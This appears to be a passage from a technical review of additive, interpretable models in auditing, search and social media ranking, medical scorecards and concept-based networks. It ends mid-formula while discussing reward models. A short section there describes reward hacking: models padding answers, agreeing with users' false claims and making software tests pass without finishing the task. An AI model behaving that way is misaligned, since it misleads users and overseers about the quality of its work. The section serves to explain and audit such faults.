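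These advantages did not extend to the decisions that matter most in an audit. Few people in any group mentioned suspecting the data, the model or the tool, and the groups did not differ significantly in this or in how ready they thought the model was for use. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably, although the age data still contained the planted fault. The survey could have missed a modest difference between the tools, but neither tool made most people cautious. Most kinds of explanation also did not lead people to reject a faulty model in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers.

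Participants often misunderstood both tools. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score in a single-case explanation represented, and 1.9% could do so for the single-feature plots. Around half did not understand the charts at all, and many of these mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. Some participants trusted a tool because it was popular and publicly available. Those with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. This suggests that training auditors may matter as much as the choice of tool.

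It is also unclear how much of the EBM's advantage comes from its exact decomposition. The questions tested whether people could read a chart, for example by naming the third most important feature. A clearer chart would help with that even if its numbers were estimates. The two tools drew their charts differently, and one participant complained of needing calipers to read SHAP's explanation of a single case. A better test of exactness would show both sets of numbers in the same chart design. Several of the researchers had helped develop the EBM software, although they reported EBM users' mistakes as openly as SHAP users' mistakes.

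Survey participants could not change an input and rerun the model, which is how a careful overseer would check a SHAP value, and this may have put SHAP at a disadvantage. They also could not use the EBM's strongest feature, which is the ability to edit a curve and see the scores change.

These experiments did not have people correct a model and then verify the correction, the tasks for which exact additivity has the clearest theoretical advantage. Ribeiro and colleagues came closer with LIME, when non-experts improved a text classifier by choosing words to remove, but they did not include a comparison group using an additive model. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists edit an additive model, but no group worked with an opaque model and post hoc explanations. The claim that additive models are better for correction therefore rests on their arithmetic and on case reports, without a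 controlled comparison of how well people correct the two kinds of model.

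## Additive scoring in search and social media ranking

Unlike the participants in those experiments, staff at social media companies have corrected models that were in use. The companies' feeds rank posts by a weighted sum, and staff change the weights while the product is running. Search researchers have also built additive models that rank pages or products directly from recorded features. In both cases users see the order of the items but not the score, which changes what the terms of the sum mean.

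### Terms that cancel

A ranking model usually scores each item separately and then sorts the items by score. Suppose a hotel search adds points for price, distance and the user's device. Every hotel gets the same device points because the device is the same throughout the search, so those points cannot affect the order. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020) add, in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, that most training losses for ranking use only the differences between scores. The device points cancel in those differences, so training gives the model no information about how many points each device should get.

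A score has little meaning outside its own list, because adding 10 to every score or doubling every score leaves the order unchanged. An edit to one curve still changes each item's score by a known amount, but whether the item moves depends on how close its neighbours' scores are. To find out which items rise and fall, an overseer has to apply the edit to stored lists and sort them again, which takes only arithmetic.

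### Google's ranking GAM

Zhuang and colleagues, who worked at Google, let context set the weights of the curves instead of giving it points of its own:

score = w1(q)·f1(x1) + w2(q)·f2(x2) + ... + wn(q)·fn(xn)

The x's are features of the item, such as a hotel's price, and q stands for the context features, such as the user's region. Each f is a small neural network that takes one item feature as input, as in a neural additive model. Each weight w is a sum of one term per context feature. A softmax makes the terms positive and makes the terms from each context feature add up to 1 across the weights.

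In this invented example, the device is the only context feature, and the model weights price at 0.7 on a desktop computer and 0.3 on a phone:

| Hotel | Price curve | Distance curve | Score on desktop | Score on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cheap but far away | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B, dearer but close | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Hotel A comes first on a desktop and hotel B on a phone. Once the context is known, the model is an ordinary additive model, and raising the distance curve by 0.1 raises the score by 0.03 on a desktop and 0.07 on a phone. Across contexts, each product of a weight and a curve is a restricted kind of pairwise term. The restriction makes the model easier to read, since an overseer looks at one curve per item feature and a list of weights instead of a separate surface for every pair. However, no weight is negative, so context can stretch or shrink a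 curve but cannot invert it. If a high price puts off most people but attracts those searching for luxury hotels, the model can only reduce the penalty for a high price in luxury searches.

The researchers tested the model on two public collections of search results, Yahoo and WEB30K, and on a private sample of visits to the Chrome Web Store. They scored the rankings with NDCG, which compares each ranking with the best possible one and gives the most weight to the top positions. A perfect ranking scores 100, and NDCG@5 considers only the first five positions.

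| Additive model | Yahoo | WEB30K | Chrome Web Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural, regression loss | 69.62 | 33.55 | 34.01 |
| Neural, ranking loss | 71.32 | 43.29 | 34.94 |
| Trees, ranking loss | 71.03 | 42.04 | 35.06 |
| Neural, ranking loss and context | no context features | no context features | 39.88 |

A regression loss trains the model to predict each item's relevance grade, while a ranking loss trains it to put the items in the right order. Using a ranking loss added almost 10 points on WEB30K without changing the form of the model, but the gain was much smaller on the other two datasets. On the Chrome Web Store, adding context (the user's region, language and path through the site) gained about 5 points. Nobody outside Google can repeat that test, because the data are private.

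The ranking loss also made the curves a better guide to which features matter. Zhuang and colleagues shuffled each feature's values within every list and measured how much the ranking got worse. In the model trained with a ranking loss, features that mattered more in this test tended to have curves with a larger range, while in the model trained with a regression loss, a large range did not necessarily mean that a feature was important. The researchers explain that a regression model learns to tell apart the many items at the bottom of the list, which hardly affects the quality of the ranking.

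To make the model faster, they replaced each network's curve with a line of five straight segments, a step they call distillation. The algorithm chooses the corners of the line from the percentiles of the feature's values. It repeatedly adds the corner that most reduces the squared error, then checks whether swapping any corner for another would reduce it further. The distilled models ran 17 times faster on Yahoo and 23 times faster on WEB30K, where query time fell from 48 milliseconds to 2.

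On Yahoo, distillation did not reduce accuracy. On WEB30K, NDCG@10 fell only from 45.09 to 44.15, but NDCG@1, which considers only the first result, fell from 44.31 to 41.63. The straight lines fit worst where training items are scarce, and Zhuang and colleagues note that items in those regions may have high scores. An average error over all items can therefore understate the loss of accuracy at the top of the list, where users look first. The lines are an exact decomposition of the scores that determine users' results if a company puts the distilled model into service, but only a post hoc approximation if it keeps the networks in service and shows auditors the lines.

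### The gap to unrestricted rankers

Most of the paper compares additive models with each other. In its one comparison with an unrestricted neural network, on WEB30K, the network scored an NDCG@10 of 47.31 and the additive model scored 45.09. Feeding the additive model's terms into a second network produced a model that was no longer additive but scored 48.21, so the terms contained something the first network had failed to learn.

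Boosted trees provide a harder test. LambdaMART is a widely used method that builds a ranking model from many trees. Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022), in *ILMART*, restrict it so that the result is a GA2M. They first grow trees that each use a single feature. Next they let the program grow tiny trees with two features, only to see which pairs it chooses, and discard those trees. Finally they grow new trees limited to the chosen pairs. The results on WEB30K were:

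| Model | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| EBM, single features only | 45.66 |
| Zhuang and colleagues' neural model, retrained | 45.73 |
| ILMART, single features only | 47.05 |
| EBM with up to 50 pairwise terms | 48.01 |
| ILMART with 46 pairwise terms | 49.55 |
| Unrestricted LambdaMART | about 52 |

The pairwise terms closed about half of the gap between single-feature ILMART and unrestricted LambdaMART, and the first few pairs brought most of the gain. On Yahoo they added only 0.4 points. Lucchese and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining difference on WEB30K is marked. Some of it may arise because their method pairs only features that already have their own curves, so it could miss features that predict little separately but a lot together. Krishnamoorthy found the same weakness in the standard EBM method.

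The final WEB30K model has curves for 79 of the 136 features, so an overseer would have about 125 plots to read. One of the model's most important features is the number of clicks a page has already received for the same query. The plot shows exactly how clicks affect the score, but an overseer could not learn from it that the count partly reflects earlier rankings, because people click more on pages near the top.

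### Sums of predicted reactions

The inputs to these search models are recorded facts, whereas a social media feed uses predictions from neural networks. For every post, the networks predict how likely the viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, Narayanan (2023) describes this as the standard design at most major platforms. The model is a hybrid, because people can inspect the sum but not how the networks reach their predictions.

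The next table uses four of the weights that X, formerly Twitter, published in August 2026. The two posts and their probabilities are invented.

| Reaction | Weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 8% |
| Repost | 1 | 2% | 1% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Score | | 0.147 | 0.227 |

Post B ranks higher because the network predicts more replies to it. Anyone with these numbers can work out that post A would overtake it if the reply weight fell below about 2.3. But if the network had put the chance of a report on post B at 0.1% instead of 0.01%, post B's score would be 0.016, and post A would rank far above it. The sum is exact in both cases, but it doesn't show which prediction is right. A large weight on a rare event makes the ranking very sensitive to small errors in the prediction.

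### Facebook's angry reaction

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company correcting such a formula. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported from internal documents that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted an emoji reaction, including "angry", as five likes. Internal research the following year found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to contain low-quality news, toxic content or misinformation about politics and health, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents.

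The company was slow to act on this. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that a proposal to reduce the weight of reactions failed at the last moment in 2019, and that Facebook cut the weight to one and a half likes in 2020. Facebook later set the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Inverse's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a like* attributes this change to evidence that users disliked receiving angry reactions, not to concern about the effects on society.

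After the angry weight went to zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence (Nieman Lab, 2021). Some of that improvement may have come from the other new weights. Still, this is one of the few cases in this field where a correction to a live system had a measured benefit.

Because the sum was visible, staff could read the weight of five from the start. Merrill and Oremus report that one of them warned early on that favouring controversial posts could bring more spam, abuse and clickbait. Researchers could not confirm this from the weight alone, so they had to compare the content of posts that drew different reactions. The company could then correct the formula by changing one number, without retraining the networks that made the predictions. The years of delay came from disagreement inside the company, which no form of model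 would have prevented. Outsiders learned about the weight only in 2021, from the leak.

The term's label was also misleading, even though it correctly named the angry reaction, because the formula counted that reaction as a reason to show the post to more people. The Hill adds that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, and those people did not know that doing so would promote the posts. An audit of a hybrid model therefore has to check what each predicted event indicates about a post, as well as whether the prediction is accurate.

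A second fault came from the size of the scores. Facebook could demote a post it considered harmful by halving its score, but a few posts had scores of up to a billion, according to Nieman Lab, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed. One employee wrote that the demotions for civic content were not working. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* describes another multiplier, which could raise the scores of live videos by a factor of up to 600 until Facebook reduced the maximum to 60 after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Because Facebook's formula had no upper limit on points, halving a score could not guarantee any particular result. In an additive model with bounded curves, an overseer can calculate the largest total that the other terms could reach, and so how big a penalty has to be.

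### What Twitter and X published

On 31 March 2023 Twitter released much of the code for its recommendation system. Narayanan considers the weights in the scoring formula the most important part of the disclosure and writes that no major platform had published such a formula before. Twitter had to publish the weights separately because it adjusted them too often to keep them in the code, and it had already changed them once by the time he wrote. Social Media Today lists the positive weights, and PostEverywhere, a company that sells posting software, also gives the negative ones.

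X published a new version of the system in January 2026. A transformer based on the company's Grok language model now predicts the reactions, and a weighted combination still produces the score, as X explains in the accompanying notes. The January code was mostly a demonstration. On 13 August the company added its production weights, the code that trains and runs the model, and the filters that remove posts. The fullest account is a Russian report by Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

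| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | none | 20 |
| Negative feedback other than a report | −74 | −43.2 (not interested), −58.8 (mute), −31.2 (block) |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023, a reply that the post's author then engaged with also had a weight of 75. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the current system makes about sixty predictions for each post, including how many seconds the viewer will spend on it.

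Readers soon misunderstood the new weights, writing that one report cancels 468 likes because the report weight, 234, is 468 times the like weight, 0.5. The day after the release, X's developers added a note explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will react, not the number of reactions a post has received. They also wrote that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. By that figure, the average report term is less than half the size of the average like term. The ratio of 468 is correct for the weights, but it is almost no guide to how much reports matter in practice. Outsiders also cannot infer how much less replies now count from the fall in the reply weight from 13.5 to 5, because a different network makes the predictions.

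The sum also does not determine the final order. According to Antipov, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It reduces the score of each additional post by the same author, to as little as a quarter of its original value, and then rearranges posts so that adjacent ones are less similar. These steps make a post's position depend on the rest of the list, so an overseer has to rerun the whole procedure to predict the effect of a new weight.

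Knowing exactly how much a post's score changed is not enough to know how much its audience changed. In 2023 the system multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan warns that this does not mean two to four times the reach, because reach depends on how users respond and how the system then responds to them. Only the company could measure the effect on reach, by running an experiment on its users.

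### Testing other formulas from outside

Publishing the formula did let outsiders study alternatives to it. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, rebuilt Twitter's 2023 system in a simulation using posts about the 2024 US election. They classed a post as low-credibility if it linked to an unreliable website. In their data, replies made up 33.0% of the reactions to a low-credibility post and 46.4% of those to a high-credibility post with the same total.

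Their main criticism is that adding weighted terms always lets enough expected likes make up for a lack of expected replies, at a fixed rate. Changing the weights alters the rate but does not stop the substitution. In the simulation, new weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. A threshold rule, which scales down a post's score when the network predicts too few replies and quotes, moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing overall engagement. This result held in 46 robustness checks.

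Under this rule, the effect of one term depends on others, so the score is no longer a simple sum, but a person can still read the rule and predict what it will do. The rule also relies on replies and quotes being thoughtful, but an angry reply takes effort too. Facebook's experience shows that changing a weight can sometimes be enough, perhaps because an angry reaction marks a narrower kind of post than a like does. Li and Gao's result comes from simulated users, and X has not tested the rule on real ones.

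### Inside the predicted probabilities

Outsiders cannot tell from the published weights why the network predicts that a viewer will reply to one post and ignore another. Twitter withheld its trained models and data in 2023, citing privacy, which Narayanan regards as an inherent limit on this kind of transparency. The 2026 code comes with synthetic data, so outsiders can experiment with it, but they cannot use that data to learn what the network predicts for real people.

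The network can also learn a preference that was once written in the code. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, says that earlier versions openly showed a preference for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner. He considers the January 2026 release less transparent than it seems, because a transformer now controls the selection. If that transformer had learned to favour certain authors, the preference would appear in the formula only as higher probabilities of likes and replies.

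Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, examined how much of the system outsiders could trace in the roughly 615,000 lines of code released in 2025. They started from the finished timeline and followed each decision back to the data and models behind it. They were stopped 13 times by a model, service, list or setting that was missing from the release. They sorted the parts of the system into four classes, ranging from parts whose logic and settings are both visible to parts that the code mentions only by name. The parts that filter and rank posts fell into the two least visible classes. They also found 36 references to settings in old code that the system no longer reaches, which a careless auditor could have mistaken for settings still in use.

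The August 2026 release made some missing settings public, including the production weights. It also gave some users a tool, "Under the Hood", that exports data on how the system has affected their account and posts (Pensler, *Auf GitHub*, 2026). Users can learn from it that a label limited a post's visibility, which they could not learn from the weights. But outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code, a general problem that Bekavac and Mayer also raise.

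The EU's Digital Services Act may give some outsiders more information. It requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, and it lets approved researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks. Researchers could usefully request a sample of predicted probabilities and a record of what the viewers then did. They could then check whether posts with a predicted reply rate of 4% draw replies from 4% of viewers. Most labels inside a neural network can't be tested nearly as clearly. Researchers could also re-sort the sample using other weights. They would still need post hoc methods or experiments on the network itself to find out what in a post led to the prediction.

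## Scorecards and hybrid models in medicine

Some medical models for images and signals add up a network's predictions, as a social media feed does. Medicine also uses the simpler point scorecard, for which people supply every input.

### Choosing whole-number points

Developers often make a scorecard by fitting a logistic regression and rounding its weights. Suppose three findings have weights of 0.4 and a fourth has 1.3. Rounding gives them 0, 0, 0 and 1 point, so the score omits 1.2 units of log-odds for a patient with the three weaker findings. Scaling the weights so that the largest is 5 before rounding gives 2, 2, 2 and 5 points. But each point is then worth much less than one unit of log-odds, so the usual conversion to a probability gives risks that are far too extreme.

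Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, avoid rounding by searching directly for the best whole-number card. Their method, RiskSLIM, minimises

average logistic loss + C × number of items on the card

The logistic loss is large when the card gives a low probability to what happened. C sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to remove an item. The points must be whole numbers within a range such as −5 to 5, and the developer can add other rules, such as a maximum number of items.

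With 20 features and 11 possible values for each, there are more than 10²⁰ cards, too many to try. The loss is bowl-shaped, so a plane touching it at any point never rises above it. RiskSLIM uses several such planes to calculate a lower limit on the loss for a whole group of cards. If that limit is higher than the loss of the best card found so far, the algorithm discards the group. Once no remaining group could contain a better card, the best card found is provably optimal.

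This proof helps an overseer find the reason for poor performance. If the optimal card fits the data badly, the cause must be the rules or the features, because no better card exists under those rules. Comparing the optimal cards with and without a rule shows how much the rule worsens the fit. But the proof covers only the fit to the training data, so an optimal card for pneumonia could still subtract a point for asthma.

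Ustun and Rudin compared RiskSLIM with six rounding-based methods on six public datasets, limiting each model to five items. RiskSLIM had the best AUC on five datasets. It also had the best calibration on five, meaning its predicted risks were closest to the observed frequencies.

### A scorecard for seizures

Seriously ill patients can have seizures without visible signs, so hospitals monitor their brain activity by electroencephalogram (EEG). Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017), in *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients*, used RiskSLIM to build a card called 2HELPS2B from 5,427 recordings at three hospitals. They allowed it at most six items:

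| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |
| Any of three patterns: lateralised periodic discharges, lateralised rhythmic delta activity, bilateral independent periodic discharges | 1 |
| Previous seizure | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern repeating more than twice a second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |

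To get the log-odds behind the published risks, subtract 3 from the number of points. A patient with a previous seizure and sporadic discharges has 2 points, so the log-odds are −1 and the risk is 27%. If a second reader decides that the discharges were an artefact, the patient loses one point and the risk falls to 12%.

The card had an AUC of 0.819 and a calibration error of 2.7%. An ordinary logistic regression under the same limits had almost the same AUC, 0.821, but a calibration error of 8.9%, so RiskSLIM's advantage was more accurate risk estimates. A regression allowed 21 variables and fractional weights had an AUC of 0.837 and a calibration error of 2.0%.

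Some of the lost accuracy may come from the second item, which gives three patterns the same point. Seizures occurred in 44% of patients with lateralised periodic discharges but in 28% of those with either of the other two patterns. These percentages are not adjusted for the patients' other findings, but a neurologist can see on the card that the three patterns score the same and question it.

Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, tested the card on 2,111 new patients at six centres. The AUC was 0.804 and the calibration error 4.0%, below the study's limit of 5%. The table compares the predicted risks with the proportion of patients who had seizures in each study:

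| Score | Predicted | 2017 study | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 (or more, in 2020) | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The card's predicted risk at a score of 2 is too low in both studies. A hospital could correct this by printing 34% beside that score, without changing anyone's points. Nobody could have found the error from the card alone, without comparing its predictions with outcomes.

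The 2020 study also calculated the score from the first hour of EEG alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure in that hour. Later seizures occurred in 3.1% of patients with a score of 0, 12.0% of those with 1 and 26.6% of those with 2 or more. The researchers recommend monitoring these groups for at least 1, 12 and 24 hours respectively. Their data came from past medical records, so the study supports the predicted risks but does not show whether patients do better when doctors follow the recommendations.

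Hospitals have begun to use the score. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* describes a project at the University of Texas Medical Branch to safely shorten monitoring for low-risk patients. The project counts a score of 2 as low risk, whereas the 2020 study puts it in the group that needs at least 24 hours of monitoring. The card gives a risk for every score, so any colleague can see this disagreement and ask for the reason.

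Other researchers are extending the score to new uses. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* applies it to routine EEGs, although the original data contained no recording shorter than six hours. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether it is related to recovery and death in hospital. RiskSLIM optimized the points to predict seizures, so good calibration for seizures doesn't show that the points suit another outcome.

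### Networks that supply the findings

2HELPS2B still needs a trained person to read the EEG. A hybrid model gives this job to a neural network and keeps the sum. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues proposed in 2020 and which Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*. It works in four steps:

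1. Experts choose a list of concepts, such as "spiculated margin" (a lesion edge with fine spikes), and mark whether each is present in every training image.
2. A network learns to convert an image into one number per concept, often a probability.
3. A final layer learns to predict the diagnosis from these numbers alone. If this layer is linear, it is an additive head.
4. When the model is in use, a clinician can replace a concept's number that looks wrong and recalculate the result.

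Developers can train the concept network first and the final layer afterwards, or train both together.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built a related model for breast lesions on mammograms, which also shows why it gave each concept its score. Their network divides the image into a 14-by-14 grid and compares each cell with 11 prototypes. Each prototype is a small patch of a training image that is typical of one kind of margin. For each prototype, the model averages the similarity scores of the nine best-matching cells. Weighted sums of these averages give scores for three kinds of margin: circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct and spiculated. The final layer then calculates

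log-odds of cancer = −1.55 − 0.16 × circumscribed − 0.10 × indistinct + 0.06 × spiculated

Raising the spiculated score by 10 therefore always adds 0.6 to the log-odds. A radiologist can also judge whether the matching patches really resemble the lesion.

On 75 test lesions, the results were:

| Source of the prediction | AUC for cancer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype model | 0.84 | 0.74–0.94 |
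| Unrestricted neural network | 0.87 | 0.82–0.93 |
| Radiologists | 0.91 | 0.85–0.97 |

The test is too small to show whether the additive layer reduces accuracy. The researchers also excluded 620 of their 1,136 images, mostly because the lesion's margin was obscured, so the model applies to fewer than half of the lesions they collected.

Barnett and colleagues point out that doctors recommend a biopsy for any lesion with more than a 2% chance of cancer. Lowering an estimate from 95% to 5% would therefore not change the recommendation, and a model can influence the decision only if it gives reasons that a radiologist can check. They did not study whether radiologists benefit from those reasons, leaving that to future work.

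### When "margin" means more than the margin

Concept leakage can make the reasons wrong even when the sum is exact. Suppose a simpler model calculates the log-odds of cancer as −2 + 4 × margin, where "margin" runs from 0 (smooth) to 1 (spiculated). Two women have lesions with identical margins, which a radiologist would place at 0.5. One woman is older, and the density of the healthy tissue in the image reveals this. If the developers trained both parts of the model together, the network may have learned to predict cancer better by raising the margin value for older women:

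| | Older woman | Younger woman |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The model's margin value | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Log-odds of cancer | 0 | −0.8 |
| Risk of cancer | 50% | 31% |

The 0.2 difference in margin value accounts for exactly 0.8 of log-odds, as the formula requires. But the explanation attributes the gap to lesion shape when the cause is age, and an auditor looking for an age term would find none. If the radiologist corrects the younger woman's value to 0.5, her risk rises to 50%, partly because the correction removes information about her age.

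Barnett and colleagues found something similar when they trained ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network, on the same mammograms. About half of the image area that most strongly matched its margin prototypes lay outside the lesion. The model added up its evidence correctly, but much of the evidence labeled as margin evidence came from the surrounding tissue.

One remedy is to train in stages. Barnett and colleagues finished training the margin scores before fitting the cancer formula, so the cancer labels could not influence them. This removes the incentive in the invented example. But if density helps the network predict which margin label a radiologist gave, the margin score will still carry information about density, and the final layer will use it.

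Another remedy is to train the network on which parts of the image matter. A radiologist marked the relevant part of the margin on just 30 images, and training penalised matches elsewhere. In the resulting model, 94% of the strongest matching area lay inside the lesion and 41% lay on the marked part of the margin, compared with 51% and 24% for ProtoPNet. Some of this gain may have come from averaging nine cells instead of using only the best match, as ProtoPNet does. The measure is also imperfect, because a cell in a deep network's grid can contain information from a much larger part of the image.

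Developers can also limit how much information each concept carries. A yes-or-no value cannot distinguish 0.5 from 0.3, although age may still determine how a borderline case is classified. This limit can reduce accuracy if the concepts leave out something useful. Concept embedding models instead give each concept several numbers. As Kůr and colleagues note, these numbers can hold predictive information beyond whether the concept is present, which leaves more room for leakage.

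None of these remedies guarantees that a label is accurate, and measuring where the matches lie cannot detect leakage, so an overseer should test for leakage directly. For the mammography model, this would mean taking lesions that radiologists gave the same margin label and checking whether the model's margin scores still predict the patients' ages.

If a prototype itself is faulty, an expert can remove it. The mammography model started with 15 prototypes, and pruning lowered the AUC for classifying margins by only 0.004.

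### Prototypes for EEG

The same approach can help people read EEGs. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, built a model that detects epileptiform discharges between seizures, which even trained neurologists find difficult. It compares a recording with similar ones from the training data and shows how they match in shape and location. If a hospital used such a detector to fill in 2HELPS2B, one missed discharge would lower the log-odds by exactly 1. The neurologist could then check the similar recordings to see why the detector missed it.

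*Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes an interpretable model used to help clinicians classify EEG patterns that range from seizures to signs of brain injury. Researchers can credit the explanations with such an improvement only if a comparison group sees the same predictions without them. In the experiment with neurosurgeons, the prediction alone produced nearly all of the gain.

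### Concepts inside a clinical language model

Doctors cannot label every concept that might matter in a long hospital note. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) instead search for concepts inside a language model. The model reads a discharge note from intensive care and predicts whether the patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Their method is meant to keep the model from learning shortcuts from the note's template or punctuation.

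A sparse autoencoder first breaks the activity at one layer of the model into thousands of features. For each feature, a second language model describes three times what the ten passages that activate it most strongly have in common. If it classifies the feature every time as reflecting formatting or the removal of patients' names, and as unrelated to mortality, the method subtracts that feature from the layer's activity. The layers above then learn to predict without it.

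In one comparison, this raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting the unwanted text from the notes raised it almost as much, to 0.855. Across eight main comparisons with ordinary training, the AUC rose in five, four of them significantly, and fell slightly in three. All the notes came from one institution, so Mu and Chen could not test whether the method helps with another hospital's templates. Some shortcuts may also survive, because any activity the autoencoder fails to capture passes through unchanged.

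The layers above are not additive, so Mu and Chen explain each prediction with a post hoc attribution. They multiply a feature's activity by the rate at which the log-odds change in that feature's direction. The result estimates how much the log-odds would fall if someone removed the feature. One backward pass through the network estimates every feature's effect, whereas measuring the effects exactly requires a separate run for each feature.

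They then checked the estimates by removing features, about 180 in each of 30 notes. The estimated and true effects had an average rank correlation of 0.976, so the estimates were very reliable for ranking features. They were less reliable for the size of the effects, with errors averaging 38% of that size, so an auditor should still remove a feature before stating how much it matters.

The check could also have missed a less active feature whose effect the method underestimated, because it covered only the features that were most active or had the largest estimates. The researchers removed features one at a time, so they did not test for interactions between them. Still, this is the kind of direct check that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, because the researchers removed the features and measured the result.

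The check tests how the features behave but doesn't establish what they mean. One feature that raises the predicted risk is described in the paper's main list as a flare-up of chronic lung disease, but in a longer list as worsening symptoms in general. Its sample passage mentions fever, worsening pain and drainage, which sounds like the standard advice on when to call a doctor after leaving hospital. If so, the feature may partly reflect a template, which the method was supposed to remove.

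The feature with the largest upward effect in the longer list describes a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, which is strange because that finding is reassuring. Like the asthma term in the pneumonia model, it deserves investigation before anyone relies on the predictions. The attribution method is less likely to be the cause because its results agree with real removals.

### How much of the prediction the concepts explain

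Kůr and colleagues prove limits on the error of explanations like these. Their framework splits a network into a lower part, which turns the input into internal activity, and an upper part, which turns that activity into a score. An encoder converts the activity into concepts, and a decoder tries to rebuild the activity from them. Running the upper part on the rebuilt activity gives a second score, based only on the concepts. The framework guarantees that

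difference between the two scores ≤ L × reconstruction error

L is the most that the upper part's score can change per unit of change in the activity. If the reconstruction error is 0.1 and L is 3, the scores differ by at most 0.3. A difference of 0.3 in log-odds would move a patient's risk from 50% to about 57%. But both errors are root-mean-square averages over many cases, so the difference for one patient can be larger. If L is large, the limit may be too loose to be useful.

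Kůr and colleagues also show that if the decoder and the upper part together form a linear function plus a constant, three common attribution methods agree on each concept's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the concept-based score. One of these methods removes a concept and measures the change, so in the linear case all three correctly predict the effect of removal. If the function is curved, the contributions may not add up to the score, and the paper gives an upper limit on the additional error based on how sharply the function curves.

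These guarantees apply to the numbers and would still hold if someone shuffled the concepts' names. The mammography model calculates its cancer score from the three margin scores alone, so those scores explain the prediction completely, whether or not they also contain information about the patient's age. Such leakage can even make an explanation look more complete, because a margin score that also encodes age helps to reproduce the model's score.

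## Additive heads on language models and reward models

Developers have tried additive heads on language models, whose final layer scores every candidate for the next word, and on reward models, separate networks that grade a language model's answers during training. The mammography model could rely on three kinds of margin that radiologists already use. Nobody has a comparable list for everything a chatbot might write, so these heads add up thousands of terms that software finds or labels.

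### Reward models and their faults

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt in which a person has marked the better one. The difference between two answers' rewards is the predicted log-odds that a person would prefer the first. Developers then train the language model to write answers that earn high rewards. As in search ranking, a term that adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt has no effect.

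A fault in the reward model can therefore become a fault in the language model. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer longer ones, the reward model may give points for length, and the language model will learn to pad its answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) mentions two other forms: agreeing with a user's false statement, and making software tests pass without completing the task. An ordinary reward model returns only the total, which does not separate points for length from points for quality.

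ArmoRM, released in 2024, was an early attempt to split the reward into separate parts. Models like it predict ratings on several named dimensions, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and combine them in a weighted sum. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* that this requires people to rate answers on every dimension, which is expensive and subjective. They also note that each rating is itself opaque, so an overseer can see that "helpfulness" raised the reward but not why the network rated the answer as helpful.

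### A reward made of features

Zhang and colleagues' own model, SARM, replaces the rated dimensions with features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to copy a larger network's internal state by way of a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Dz + b

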